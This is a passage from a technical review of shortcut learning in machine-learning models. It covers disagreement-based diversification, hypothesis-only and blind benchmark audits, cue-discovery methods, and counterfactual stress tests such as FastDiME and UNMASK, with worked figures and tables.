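Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method at about the same time. Diversity-By-disAgreement Training (D-BAT) trains separate models one after another. The first model is an ordinary one. The second has to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on each unlabelled input. For two classes, the penalty on an input is

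$$-\log\left(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\right),$$

where p_1(0) is the first model's probability for class 0, and the other terms follow the same pattern. If both models are 90% sure of "cow", the penalty is 1.71. If the first is 90% sure of "cow" and the second is 90% sure of "camel", it falls to 0.20. The researchers found that training both models at once was unstable and could lose the simplest rule, which is sometimes the right one.

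D-BAT also improved accuracy under complete correlation. When colour always matched the label in training, accuracy on randomly coloured digits rose from 12.3% to 90.2%. On images pairing digits with vehicles, it rose from 50.0% to 73.3%, but it was only 58.0% when the unlabelled images paired digits with other things, such as frogs and cats. The researchers used labelled validation images in which the shortcut was random to choose the better of the two models, so these results also relied on labelled counterexamples.

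Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity. In their example, the unlabelled data consists entirely of counterexamples, so the two rules always give opposite answers. Their mutual information is then at its maximum, and DivDis would avoid the pair it should find. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the unlabelled data also contained familiar combinations.

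The cow and camel example shows why the two methods suit different data. The table compares a head that uses the animal with one that uses the ground, given equal numbers of cows and camels. DivDis favours low mutual information, and D-BAT favours frequent disagreement.

| Unlabelled photographs where ground matches animal | Mutual information | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 100% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
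| 95% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0% |

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied what they call the spurious ratio, the share of unlabelled inputs on which the shortcut gives the right answer. On MNIST-CIFAR, D-BAT did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the ratio moved away from these values. Changing the number of models or the strength of the disagreement penalty did not make up for the loss. A developer who has not identified the shortcut cannot measure this ratio, so they have little basis for choosing between the methods.

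Results also depended on the network's design and pretraining. The second-best combination scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best, and accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which would be best. Benoit and colleagues also built a task with two different sets of unlabelled data, where the choice of set changed which network did better. A simple fully connected network scored 89.2% with the first set and 55.4% with the second, while a ResNet-18 scored 56.7% and 77.0%.

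Training more models did not solve the problem. On the modified Waterbirds, D-BAT with the second-best network had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% whether it trained two models or five. The researchers assumed that someone would always choose the best model, so the accuracy was low because none of the models was good enough.

They also prove that a large and diverse set of models can be useless. Suppose two unlabelled photographs both show cows. One model answers cow and camel, the second answers camel and cow, and the third answers camel for both. Any two of them agree on at most one photograph, yet none gets more than one right. The general result covers 2n − 1 models on n inputs, with no model more than 50% accurate. Diversity helps only if training already tends to produce sensible rules, including the intended one.

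Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, try to make the method less dependent on the mix of unlabelled inputs by requiring the models to disagree confidently on only some of them. ACE matched or outperformed existing methods on benchmarks with complete spurious correlation.

### Unlabelled data that share the shortcut

All these successes depended on unlabelled data in which the competing features sometimes point to different answers. If every unlabelled cow is on grass and every camel is on sand, the animal head and the ground head agree on every photograph. DivDis then gives this pair the highest possible penalty, as the last row of the table shows. The heads could reduce the penalty only by disagreeing about these photographs, perhaps because of lighting or some other detail unrelated to the task, and such disagreements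 would give a person nothing useful to resolve. Benoit and colleagues found that both methods fall to chance accuracy as the spurious ratio approaches 1.

*Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) describes the same requirement for another method, in which a model biased towards shapes and one biased towards textures label data for each other. If the correlation also holds in the unlabelled data, no example there can contradict it. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) supports the same point for learning from several environments, where even unlimited data may not identify the right features if the shortcut does not vary between environments.

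Unlabelled data can also introduce a new shortcut. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when a network can easily tell unlabelled images from training images. The second model can then keep using the original shortcut on the training images and disagree with the first model only on images it recognises as unlabelled. Large networks do this more easily, which is one reason the best weight for the disagreement penalty ranged from 1 to one millionth across their experiments.

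In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) list the need for suitable extra data and the amount of computation as weaknesses of disagreement training. Some researchers have tried to do without such data. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks in successive rounds, using an analysis of how their weights change during training to push later rounds towards new features. On MNIST-CIFAR, networks from later rounds contained more information about the vehicles. In language models, however, several ways of encouraging diversity did no better than independent training runs.

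### Generating the missing combinations

If no one can collect the missing combinations, a developer might try to generate them. Pagliardini and colleagues looked for small changes to training inputs that would make two models disagree. This worked for points on a plane, but they report that it does not work for complex images. Deep networks are so sensitive that tiny changes can make the models disagree even when they use the same features.

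The method in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains heads to disagree on blurred satellite images in order to flag unfamiliar inputs. Blurring is easy, but it does not create images that separate an object from its usual background, such as a cow on sand instead of grass.

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, on completely correlated data. They found that partway through training, the models generated combinations absent from the data. Models trained too little produced images that looked unlike the originals, while those trained too long mostly reproduced the original combinations. To measure this on simple coloured shapes, the researchers used a classifier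 trained on every combination, which a developer with only correlated data would not have.

They then trained sets of 100 networks to disagree on the generated images, using five measures of disagreement. Without disagreement training, every network relied mainly on the shortcut. With the most effective measure for each dataset, 11% of networks switched to another feature on the coloured shapes, 23% on one set of face photographs and 9% on CelebA. When the networks were trained to disagree on real images with the missing combinations instead, 16%, 38% and 14% switched.

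Most of the networks still depended on shortcuts, although the paper's abstract describes the generated images as sufficient to remove that dependence. A few good networks out of 100 could be enough if someone can pick them out with labelled examples. But average validation accuracy fell from 85.7% to 65.0% in the CelebA set where 9% of the networks switched away from the shortcut.

### Ambiguous data and deployed models

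When two heads fit the labels equally well but disagree on realistic new inputs, the labelled data are ambiguous. The developer still doesn't know whether a model already in use relies on the shortcut, because the heads were trained to disagree and one of them may follow a rule that ordinary training would rarely produce.

*UNMASK* (2026) searches text data for attributes that correlate with the labels, then tests which of them a trained classifier uses. Similarly, a hospital that trained one head on surgical ink and another on the lesion would still need to test which one its existing melanoma classifier uses. It could run the classifier on photographs on which the heads disagree, such as harmless moles with ink, and check which head's answers the classifier matches.

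## Searching the dataset for cues a model could exploit

A developer can test whether the background alone is enough to predict the label by cutting the birds out of the photographs and training a new classifier on what is left. On the reduced Waterbirds collection, such a classifier could be right every time. The test works even when accuracy cannot show whether the original classifier used the bird or the background, because it needs no photographs in which the background and the label disagree. It gives the clearest result when the two always match.

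In a partial-input test, researchers remove a part of the input that the task should require, train a model on the rest, and compare its accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer.

### Hypothesis-only tests

The best-known partial-input tests come from natural language inference, the task behind MultiNLI. Each example has two sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis, and its label is neutral if the hypothesis neither follows from the premise nor contradicts it. The label depends on how the two sentences relate, so a model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing.

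In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave only the hypotheses to a simple classifier that uses single words and word pairs. On SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs, its accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common class. On MultiNLI's two test sets, its accuracy was 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common class.

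The cues came from the way crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a premise, such as a photo caption, and wrote one sentence for each class. To write a sentence that followed from the premise, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral sentence, they added a reason or purpose. For a contradiction, they used negation words or "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their example for a caption about two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became strong cues.

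*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested models that see only the hypothesis on ten datasets. They did better than always guessing the most common class on six of them. On one dataset, which asks about properties such as whether someone was aware of an event, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. On another it scored 85.3%, the same as always guessing the most common class.

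### Training on the test set

Comparing accuracy with guessing is harder to interpret for large language models, because they may have learned the answer in training. For example, a model can estimate the height of a refrigerator in a video without access to the video. Researchers therefore often run a "blind" test, in which they withhold the image or video and count how many questions the model still gets right.

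Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, argue that blind tests miss patterns that a model could learn from the questions. In VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of indoor scenes, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of 64 cases and a bookcase in none of 42. Brown and colleagues propose that designers look for such patterns before release:

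1. Split the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Fine-tune a language model on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four parts, with no images.
3. Score the model on the remaining part, and repeat until every question has had its turn.
4. Subtract the score that the same model had before this training.

The last step distinguishes between what the model already knew and what it learned from the test set. The table gives the results for Qwen2-7B. The score is the average probability of the correct option or, for numerical questions, a measure of how close the answer was.

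| Test | Before training | After training | Gain (from unrounded scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

MMStar served as a control because its designers had chosen questions that need the image. In an ordinary blind test, the untrained model would score about the same on MMStar as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, where it scored 25.5. Training raised the VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points and the MMStar score by 5.4. MMMU showed the opposite pattern, in that GPT-4o, a much larger model, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, but training on the questions helped Qwen2-7B little. GPT-4o therefore probably relied on general knowledge.

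These patterns can distort a model's apparent progress. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so a model could get most of the gain without seeing the video.

The procedure also scores each question by how easy it is to answer blind, which helps designers decide what to rewrite or remove. In a trial with hand-written filters, Brown and colleagues removed 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench. The fine-tuned model scored 12.4 points higher with video than without it before the filtering, and 16.7 points higher afterward. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points. Fine-tuning still raised the blind score by 11.7 points on the remaining questions, so the filters had not removed every shortcut.

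It is also not obvious which questions to remove. A faster version of the audit uses a random forest, a set of decision trees that work from hand-chosen features of the question. Of the 200 questions that the language model ranked as most suspect, only 68 were among the 1,000 that the random forest ranked as most suspect. Removing examples can also create a new cue. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if every contradiction containing "no" were deleted, "no" would then indicate one of the other two classes.

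### Automatic searches for candidate cues

A partial-input test shows that some part of the input predicts the label, but not which words or details are responsible. For text, the simplest search is to count. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, test every word in a dataset with

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where n is the number of times the word appears, p̂ is the share of those appearances in a given class, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information, which is one third for SNLI. Because SNLI has about 28,000 different words, they set a strict threshold, which works out at a z of about 5. A word that appears 100 times then needs about 57% of its appearances in one class to stand out, while a word that appears 10,000 times needs only about 36%.

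The test therefore picks up common words that lean slightly toward one label, which earlier searches for strongly skewed words had missed. Among the strongest signals were "for" and "to", which are associated with neutral sentences, and "there" and "near", which are associated with sentences that follow from the premise. When Gardner and colleagues gave a trained model single-word inputs, the average probability it assigned to the associated class was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with high z-scores than for words with low ones.

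In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) start from a trained model instead of the raw counts. They list the words to which a sentiment classifier gives most weight, then drop those that matter equally in a second dataset. This removes "great", which is useful in reviews of both films and restaurants, but keeps "Spielberg", which is useful only for films. Finally, they replace each remaining word with similar ones. If the model's accuracy changes a lot, they treat the word as a likely shortcut.

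Three people judged whether each candidate word determined the sentiment of the sentences it appeared in. For film reviews, they accepted 2% of the top 50 words as shortcuts after the first step, 4% after the second and 32% after the third. For kitchen products, the share rose from 78% to 100%, with brand names such as Pyrex and Cuisinart high on the list.

The second step needs a dataset without the shortcut. If reviewers praised Spielberg in both collections, the method would treat his name like the word "great" and remove it from the list of suspected shortcuts. A developer whose datasets all share the cue would do better with a simple count, which would still flag the name.

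Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) look for cues in images, which have no ready-made words to count. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, they use a network that compresses each image into a list of 10 or 32 numbers and then rebuilds the image from the list. Training encourages each number to describe a separate property, such as brightness or orientation. The method ranks the numbers by how much their values differ between classes. It then changes one number at a time and shows the rebuilt images to a person, who can see what the number represents.

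In all six datasets they tried, the shortcut was among the three highest-ranked numbers. They recovered the background shortcut in Waterbirds and the gender shortcut in CelebA. They also found what seems to be a new shortcut in a collection of lemon photographs, where close-ups tended to show bad lemons and distant shots good ones.

Such a network has trouble separating properties that always occur together. In a set of chest X-rays for detecting COVID-19, changing the number that controlled how close the patient appeared to the scanner also changed the appearance of the lungs. If bird type and background always matched, changing a single number might turn a landbird on land into a waterbird on water. A person looking at the rebuilt pictures would still see the background change. A faint ruler mark might be harder to spot, because it could disappear when the network compresses the image.

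### Exploitable cues and cues a model uses

Finding a cue in the data does not prove that any particular model uses it. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into examples their hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. One of the best models of the time scored 93.4% on the first set and 72.7% on the second. They concluded that such models relied heavily on clues in the hypothesis. The drop is consistent with that conclusion, but it could also occur because the examples in the second set are harder.

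In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether NLI models ignore the premise. They took examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had answered correctly and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct answer changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise described the girl walking the ox in a green field, and the new one described her riding it in the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer both times.

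A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI examples, with both premise and hypothesis, correctly labeled about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs, so it was using the premise. But its accuracy was only 42% when the edit turned a neutral pair into one where the hypothesis follows from the premise.

A model trained on SNLI benefits from learning about premises, since the clues in the hypothesis settle only about 70% of the examples. When a cue settles every example, the model has no incentive to learn anything else. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found a dataset very close to that extreme. It contains 311 logs from an AI agent that plays text-based games. The dataset's designers inserted an error at one step of each log, and a language model acting as judge has to name the step. In 310 of the logs, the agent's written reasoning stops at the faulty step, a side effect of how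 the error was inserted. The rule "choose the last step with reasoning" is therefore 99.7% accurate.

Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps, which moved the cue and left the error where it was. Some of the judges had not been trained on this dataset, while others had been fine-tuned on its labels, with two runs for each model size.

| Judge | Accuracy on original logs | Points lost when the cue moved |
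|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no training on the dataset | 58.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no training on the dataset | 57.2% | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7–100% | 30.9 and 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 99.7–100% | 97.7 and 99.0 |

The cue was equally available to every judge, but only the fine-tuned ones depended on it, and they had by far the best scores. The added text itself accounts for little of their drop in score, since it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only 4.5 points before fine-tuning.

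Even equal scores can come from different rules. On another benchmark of agent failures, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a classifier that uses only the words of one step at a time. Each was right on 82 of 163 failures, but only 36 of these were the same failures. The word classifier found 65.7% of the errors researchers had inserted and 20.0% of those agents had made on their own. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. A developer interested in natural failures would learn more from these separate figures than from the equal totals.

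Measuring bias in a dataset can still help predict how far accuracy will fall elsewhere. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* reports that, across 13 medical datasets, ordinary testing overestimated performance by up to 20% on average. Correcting the estimate for biases in how hospitals acquired the data brought it within 4% of external accuracy on average. Garg and colleagues' impossibility result still applies, so the correction must depend on assumptions that happened to suit these datasets.

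### When a partial-input test finds nothing

A low score on a partial-input test does not mean that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show this by hiding the answer in pairs of code words. They add one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
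|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | follows | neutral | contradicts |
| C in premise | contradicts | follows | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradicts | follows |

Each code word appears once with every answer, so one code word alone gives no information about the answer. But a model that sees the code words in both sentences can use them to determine the answer without understanding either sentence.

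Real datasets contain milder versions. The HANS shortcuts depend on how many words the premise and hypothesis share, which a model given only the hypothesis cannot detect. In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the hypotheses that follow from their premise use only words found in it, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

Feng and colleagues also gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. For example, given the word "camera", it correctly labeled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because people in SNLI captions tend to smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues consider such a noun useless to a human reader. That seems a little strong, since the noun gives some information about the scene, and some of the improvement may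 come from reasonable guesses.

The result also depends on the model used for the search and on how researchers score it. Brown and colleagues' training lowered the score on MMMU by 0.7 points when they scored the probability of the correct option, but raised it by 5.4 points when they counted correct answers. They describe a small gain as a lower bound, because a stronger model might find more. Their test cannot detect shortcuts in the images, because it removes the images.

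### Why statistics cannot identify a shortcut

On the reduced Waterbirds collection, every test described so far would flag both the bird and the background. The background counts as the shortcut only because the task is to classify the bird.

Gardner and colleagues assume that in a language task that requires understanding, no single word should predict the answer, so they treat every correlation between a word and a label as spurious. For example, "amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also be sarcastic or follow a "not". They accept that a company that only wants to sort reviews would be right to use the word.

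The assumption also has exceptions. In a dataset about which word a phrase attaches to, Gardner and colleagues' test flagged the combination of "have" and "of". They do not count it as an artefact, because a phrase that starts with "of" can almost never attach to "have" in English grammar.

A larger sample does not help either. Suppose that favourable and unfavourable reviews use "amazing" equally often, but the people collecting them throw away a share r of the unfavourable ones that contain it. The share of "amazing" reviews that are favourable is then

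$$p = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

If they throw away half, p is two thirds no matter how many reviews they collect. With more data, they could estimate p more precisely, but they still couldn't tell whether its value came from the language or from the collectors.

People who know how a dataset was made can often tell whether a predictive cue is a shortcut. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines benchmarks in which the last step of an agent's log is often labelled as the cause of failure. In one benchmark, replaying the log could confirm a decisive step for only 11.1% of failures. For the rest, the label is a convention and usually marks the point where the agent gave up. On the failures with a confirmed step, rules based on position did little better than chance. The last step predicts the label well, but only someone who knows how the annotators chose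 the label can tell that the step has little to do with the cause.

Finding the cues in the COVID-19 X-rays took the same kind of knowledge. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* traces much of the problem to training sets that combined infected patients from one source with uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. The paper warns that the same shortcuts can also appear in data from outside hospitals, so a model that relies on them may pass an external test too. A radiologist who knew where the images came from could suspect that the patient's position was a shortcut before anyone trained a model.

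## Stress tests with edited inputs and new data

A developer who suspects a cue still has to test whether a particular model depends on it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend starting with a contract, which states explicitly how the model should behave, so that a stress test could show if it doesn't. For a melanoma classifier, the contract might be that ink on the skin never changes the diagnosis. The developer cannot check this with held-out accuracy if every melanoma in the collection has ink beside it and no harmless mole does.

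### Stratified, shifted and contrastive tests

D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of stress test:

- Stratified tests split an existing test set by some feature, such as skin type, and compare the model's performance on the parts.
- Shifted tests measure average performance on data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as pixelated photographs or images from a new type of camera.
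- Contrastive tests make altered copies of each input and compare the model's answers within each set of copies.

A stratified test needs only extra annotation. The radiologist who labelled X-rays for chest drains ran one. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) ran another, in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, on software that outlines instruments in surgical video. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the software's outlines and the reference outlines was typically 0.34 lower in frames where instruments crossed than across the whole test set.

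Stratified tests don't work when the shortcut is perfectly correlated with the label. The reduced Waterbirds collection has no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, so stratifying it can't distinguish a model that classifies by the bird from one that classifies by the background.

A shifted test can still detect shortcut reliance, but only if the shift breaks the link between the cue and the label. Blurring every photograph in the reduced collection keeps that link, because the waterbirds are still on water. The two rules would give different predictions on new photographs of waterbirds on land.

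Contrastive tests also work when every evaluation set shares the shortcut, because the edit creates the combination of shortcut feature and label that those sets lack. If the edit leaves the correct label unchanged, the developer does not need to know the label, since any change in the model's answer is a failure. The result applies only to the model tested, because another training run with a different seed may produce a model that behaves differently.

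### Measuring a flip rate

The simplest measure of a counterfactual edit's effect is the flip rate, the share of inputs that move to the cue's class when someone inserts the cue:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\#\{x : f(x)\neq c \text{ and } f(x^{+})=c\}}{\#\{x : f(x)\neq c\}}$$

Here c is the class that the cue indicates, x is an input without the cue, and x⁺ is the same input with the cue added. Adebayo and colleagues call a measure of this kind the spurious score in their 2022 study of explanation methods. The flip rate is 100% for a classifier that uses only ink and 0% for one that does not use ink, even if their held-out scores are identical.

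Real models usually fall in between, and any edit can change a model's output slightly. A control edit measures that effect. Suppose a classifier has labeled 400 photographs of unmarked moles harmless. The developer makes two copies of each, one with a violet pen mark and one with a green mark of the same size in the same place, and counts how many copies the classifier now labels melanoma.

| | Melanoma with green mark | Harmless with green mark | Total |
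|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma with violet mark | 16 | 116 | 132 |
| Harmless with violet mark | 4 | 264 | 268 |
| Total | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The flip rate is 33% for violet ink and 5% for the control, a difference of 28 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 23 to 33). So the violet colour affects this classifier's predictions beyond the effect of having any mark there.

If both rates had been high, the classifier might have been responding to pen marks of any colour, or just to an unfamiliar object in the picture. Adding a smudge of the same size would help to tell these apart, because which explanation the test can rule out depends on the control.

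The 2019 study of surgical ink used real ink for its edit, which caused 41 extra false alarms. The network must therefore have changed its classification of at least 41 of the 90 harmless moles it had cleared without ink, a flip rate of at least 46%.

A flip rate can miss smaller effects. If ink raises the model's predicted probability of melanoma from 0.10 to 0.45 and the threshold is 0.50, the answer stays the same. The average change in predicted probability would reveal the effect.

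### Generated edits with FastDiME

Drawing ink on a photograph is easy. Removing a pacemaker from a chest X-ray is harder, because something has to fill in the anatomy behind it. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, do this with a diffusion model. Their method, FastDiME, has three stages:

1. Add noise to the original image, up to a chosen level.
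2. Remove the noise step by step. A separate classifier that recognises pacemakers steers the image towards "no pacemaker", while a penalty keeps it close to the original.
3. In the later steps, find where the new image differs noticeably from the original, and restore the original everywhere else.

The pacemaker classifier works poorly on noisy images, so each step needs a clean version to guide it. An earlier method, DiME, ran the rest of the noise-removal process at every step to get one. FastDiME estimates it with a single calculation:

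$$\bar{x}_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\bar{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

In this formula, x_t is the noisy image at step t, ε̄ is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise in it, and ᾱ_t is a known number that gets smaller as the noise increases. Editing 1,000 photographs of faces took 46 minutes, compared with more than 12 hours for DiME.

To check that the edits could detect shortcut reliance, Weng and colleagues trained classifiers on datasets where 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases had the cue. At 50%, the cue carried no information about the label. On a balanced test set, they then added the cue to images that lacked it, removed it from the others, and measured the average size of the change in each classifier's predicted probability. The AUC columns are for the classifiers trained on the 100% datasets.

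| Label and cue | AUC, test set with the same correlation | AUC, balanced test set | Change at 100% | Change at 75% | Change at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart: pacemaker | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung: chest drain | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion: ruler marks | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age: smile | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

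A developer who had only the matching test data would find all four classifiers nearly perfect. Editing the inputs exposes the shortcut reliance, because the predictions change more in classifiers trained on data with a stronger correlation.

However, no single threshold separates the classifiers that rely on the cue from those that don't. The change is 0.13 for the most biased chest-drain classifier and 0.12 for the pacemaker classifier trained on balanced data. The direction of the change is more informative. For the most biased pacemaker classifier, removing pacemakers lowered the average probability of an enlarged heart by 0.40, and adding them raised it by 0.26. For the one trained on balanced data, both average changes were within 0.02 of zero because the edits raised and lowered its predictions about equally.

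The chest drain example also shows why it helps to test edits in both directions. Adding a drain raised the most biased classifier's average probability of a collapsed lung by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. The classifier's AUC fell sharply on the balanced test set, so it clearly depended on drains. Removing them may have had little effect because the edits left traces of the drains behind.

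### Failed edits and changed labels

Weng and colleagues found that most failed edits came from weaknesses in the classifier that guides the editing. The guidance stops as soon as that classifier's prediction changes, which can happen while the cue is still visible to a person. Some of their edits to face photographs hardly changed the smile, while others altered more than the smile.

To control for such artefacts, the developer can run a sham edit, which puts an image with a pacemaker through the same process but keeps the pacemaker. If the tested model's answer still changes, the editing process caused the change.

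An edit that changes the correct label is a more serious problem, because a good model should then change its answer. Image generators can learn correlations from their training data. If most patients with pacemakers in that data have enlarged hearts, the generator might also shrink the heart when it removes a pacemaker. To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues trained the guiding classifier only on patients with the disease, some with the cue and some without.

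When the disease and the cue are completely correlated, the developer's data contain no patients who have the disease without the cue, so this precaution is impossible. The developer would need images from another source to train the generator, unless the cue is simple enough to edit by hand.

### Finding and testing cues in text

*UNMASK* automates both the choice of cue and the edits for text. On MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, it works in four stages:

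1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false, such as whether the second sentence contains a negation word.
2. A statistical filter keeps the patterns that correlate with a label and still do so in a separate part of the data. Removing duplicates and faulty code had already cut the 625 proposals to 172, and the filter reduced those to ten.
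3. A screen checks whether the classifier under test seems to rely on each pattern.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the correct label, and a different language model checks the result. The pattern counts as a shortcut the classifier uses if removing it significantly lowers the probability of the associated label, by more than three percentage points on average.

One full run of pattern discovery and rewriting cost $9.54. The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related model with more extensive pretraining. When the two sentences shared more than two words, removing the overlap lowered BERT's probability of "follows" by an average of 15 points. Removing negation words from the second sentence lowered BERT's probability of "contradicts" by 7.9 points.

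Both models received the same edited sentences, so each is a rough control for the other. Three of the edits that affected BERT had little effect on RoBERTa, which suggests that the editing had not simply damaged the text.

The only pattern that failed the significance test for both models was a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second. It had the strongest correlation with its label of all ten patterns, and removing it lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, more than for two of the patterns that passed. It failed because only 27 usable examples remained, which gave the test about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size. Reliance on the pattern is therefore unconfirmed, but the failure doesn't show that the models ignore it or that a strong correlation need not lead to reliance.

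A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label, including 45 of the 50 sentence pairs. Most of the errors were subtle, such as changing "never" to "rarely". Because one in ten of the sentence-pair edits changed the label, even a model that reads both sentences correctly would change some of its answers. *UNMASK* also removes several patterns at once when they occur together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each contributes.

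The screen in the third stage is a problem under complete correlation. It measures how often the classifier predicts the cue's label, k, on examples that have the cue but a different correct label:

$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\hat{y}=k \mid b(x)=1,\; y\neq k)$$

Here b(x) = 1 means that the cue is present, y is the correct label and ŷ is the classifier's prediction. The screen compares this rate with the rate on examples without the cue. If every example with the cue has the label k, no examples meet the condition, so the rate is zero divided by zero and can't be compared. The pipeline as described edits inputs only for cues that pass the screen, so it cannot confirm a perfect shortcut.

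An optional filter in the second stage can also exclude the shared shortcut. The filter drops any pattern found in more than 90% of the examples in its class, on the assumption that such a pattern must be part of what the class means. It would therefore drop a shortcut that appears in every example of its class.

A developer could avoid both obstacles by turning off the filter and skipping the screen, because the edits start from examples that have the cue, and these are plentiful under complete correlation. Skipping the screen would have made no difference in the paper's main experiments, since all ten patterns passed it for both models, on MultiNLI and on a collection of online comments.

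### Data from new places

New data can expose a failure before anyone has identified the cue. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee's 2021 study of COVID-19 detection from chest X-rays examined systems that appeared accurate but failed when tested at new hospitals. Such a drop in performance is a warning of shortcut reliance, although it could also come from different equipment or a different mix of patients.

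Good performance at a new hospital is much weaker evidence that a model has learned the intended feature, because, as DeGrave and colleagues warn, the shortcut may work there too. For example, many hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A model that recognises bedside X-rays could detect severe COVID-19 at all these hospitals and still miss patients well enough to stand.

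The value of an external test therefore depends on whether the cue stops predicting the label in the new data, and using a different hospital does not guarantee that. Developers have more control if they plan for this when collecting data. Reinke and colleagues, who drew up guidance on surgical AI with 92 experts, advise varying possible confounders across the cases in every class. In one of their examples, software infers which instruments are present from the colour of the surgeon's gloves. To prevent this, the recordings of each instrument should include several glove colours. They also recommend deliberately changing suspected cues, either in the operating room or in the images.

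Covering every combination of cues and classes is difficult with a small collection. Ten cues, each present or absent, and two classes give 2,048 combinations, while the median test set in the surgical AI papers Reinke and colleagues reviewed from a 2023 conference had 22 videos. Breaking each cue's own link with the label takes far fewer recordings, because each cue only has to be present in some cases of every class and absent in others.

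Counting each frame of a long video as a separate counterexample also overstates the evidence. The frames share a patient, a surgical team and a room, so a model's mistakes on them tend to occur together. Ten videos with an unusual glove colour are therefore much better evidence than 10,000 frames from one. When Reinke and colleagues treated videos rather than frames as the independent units, the confidence interval for one measure of action recognition became 13.3 times as wide.

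### When a model has several shortcuts

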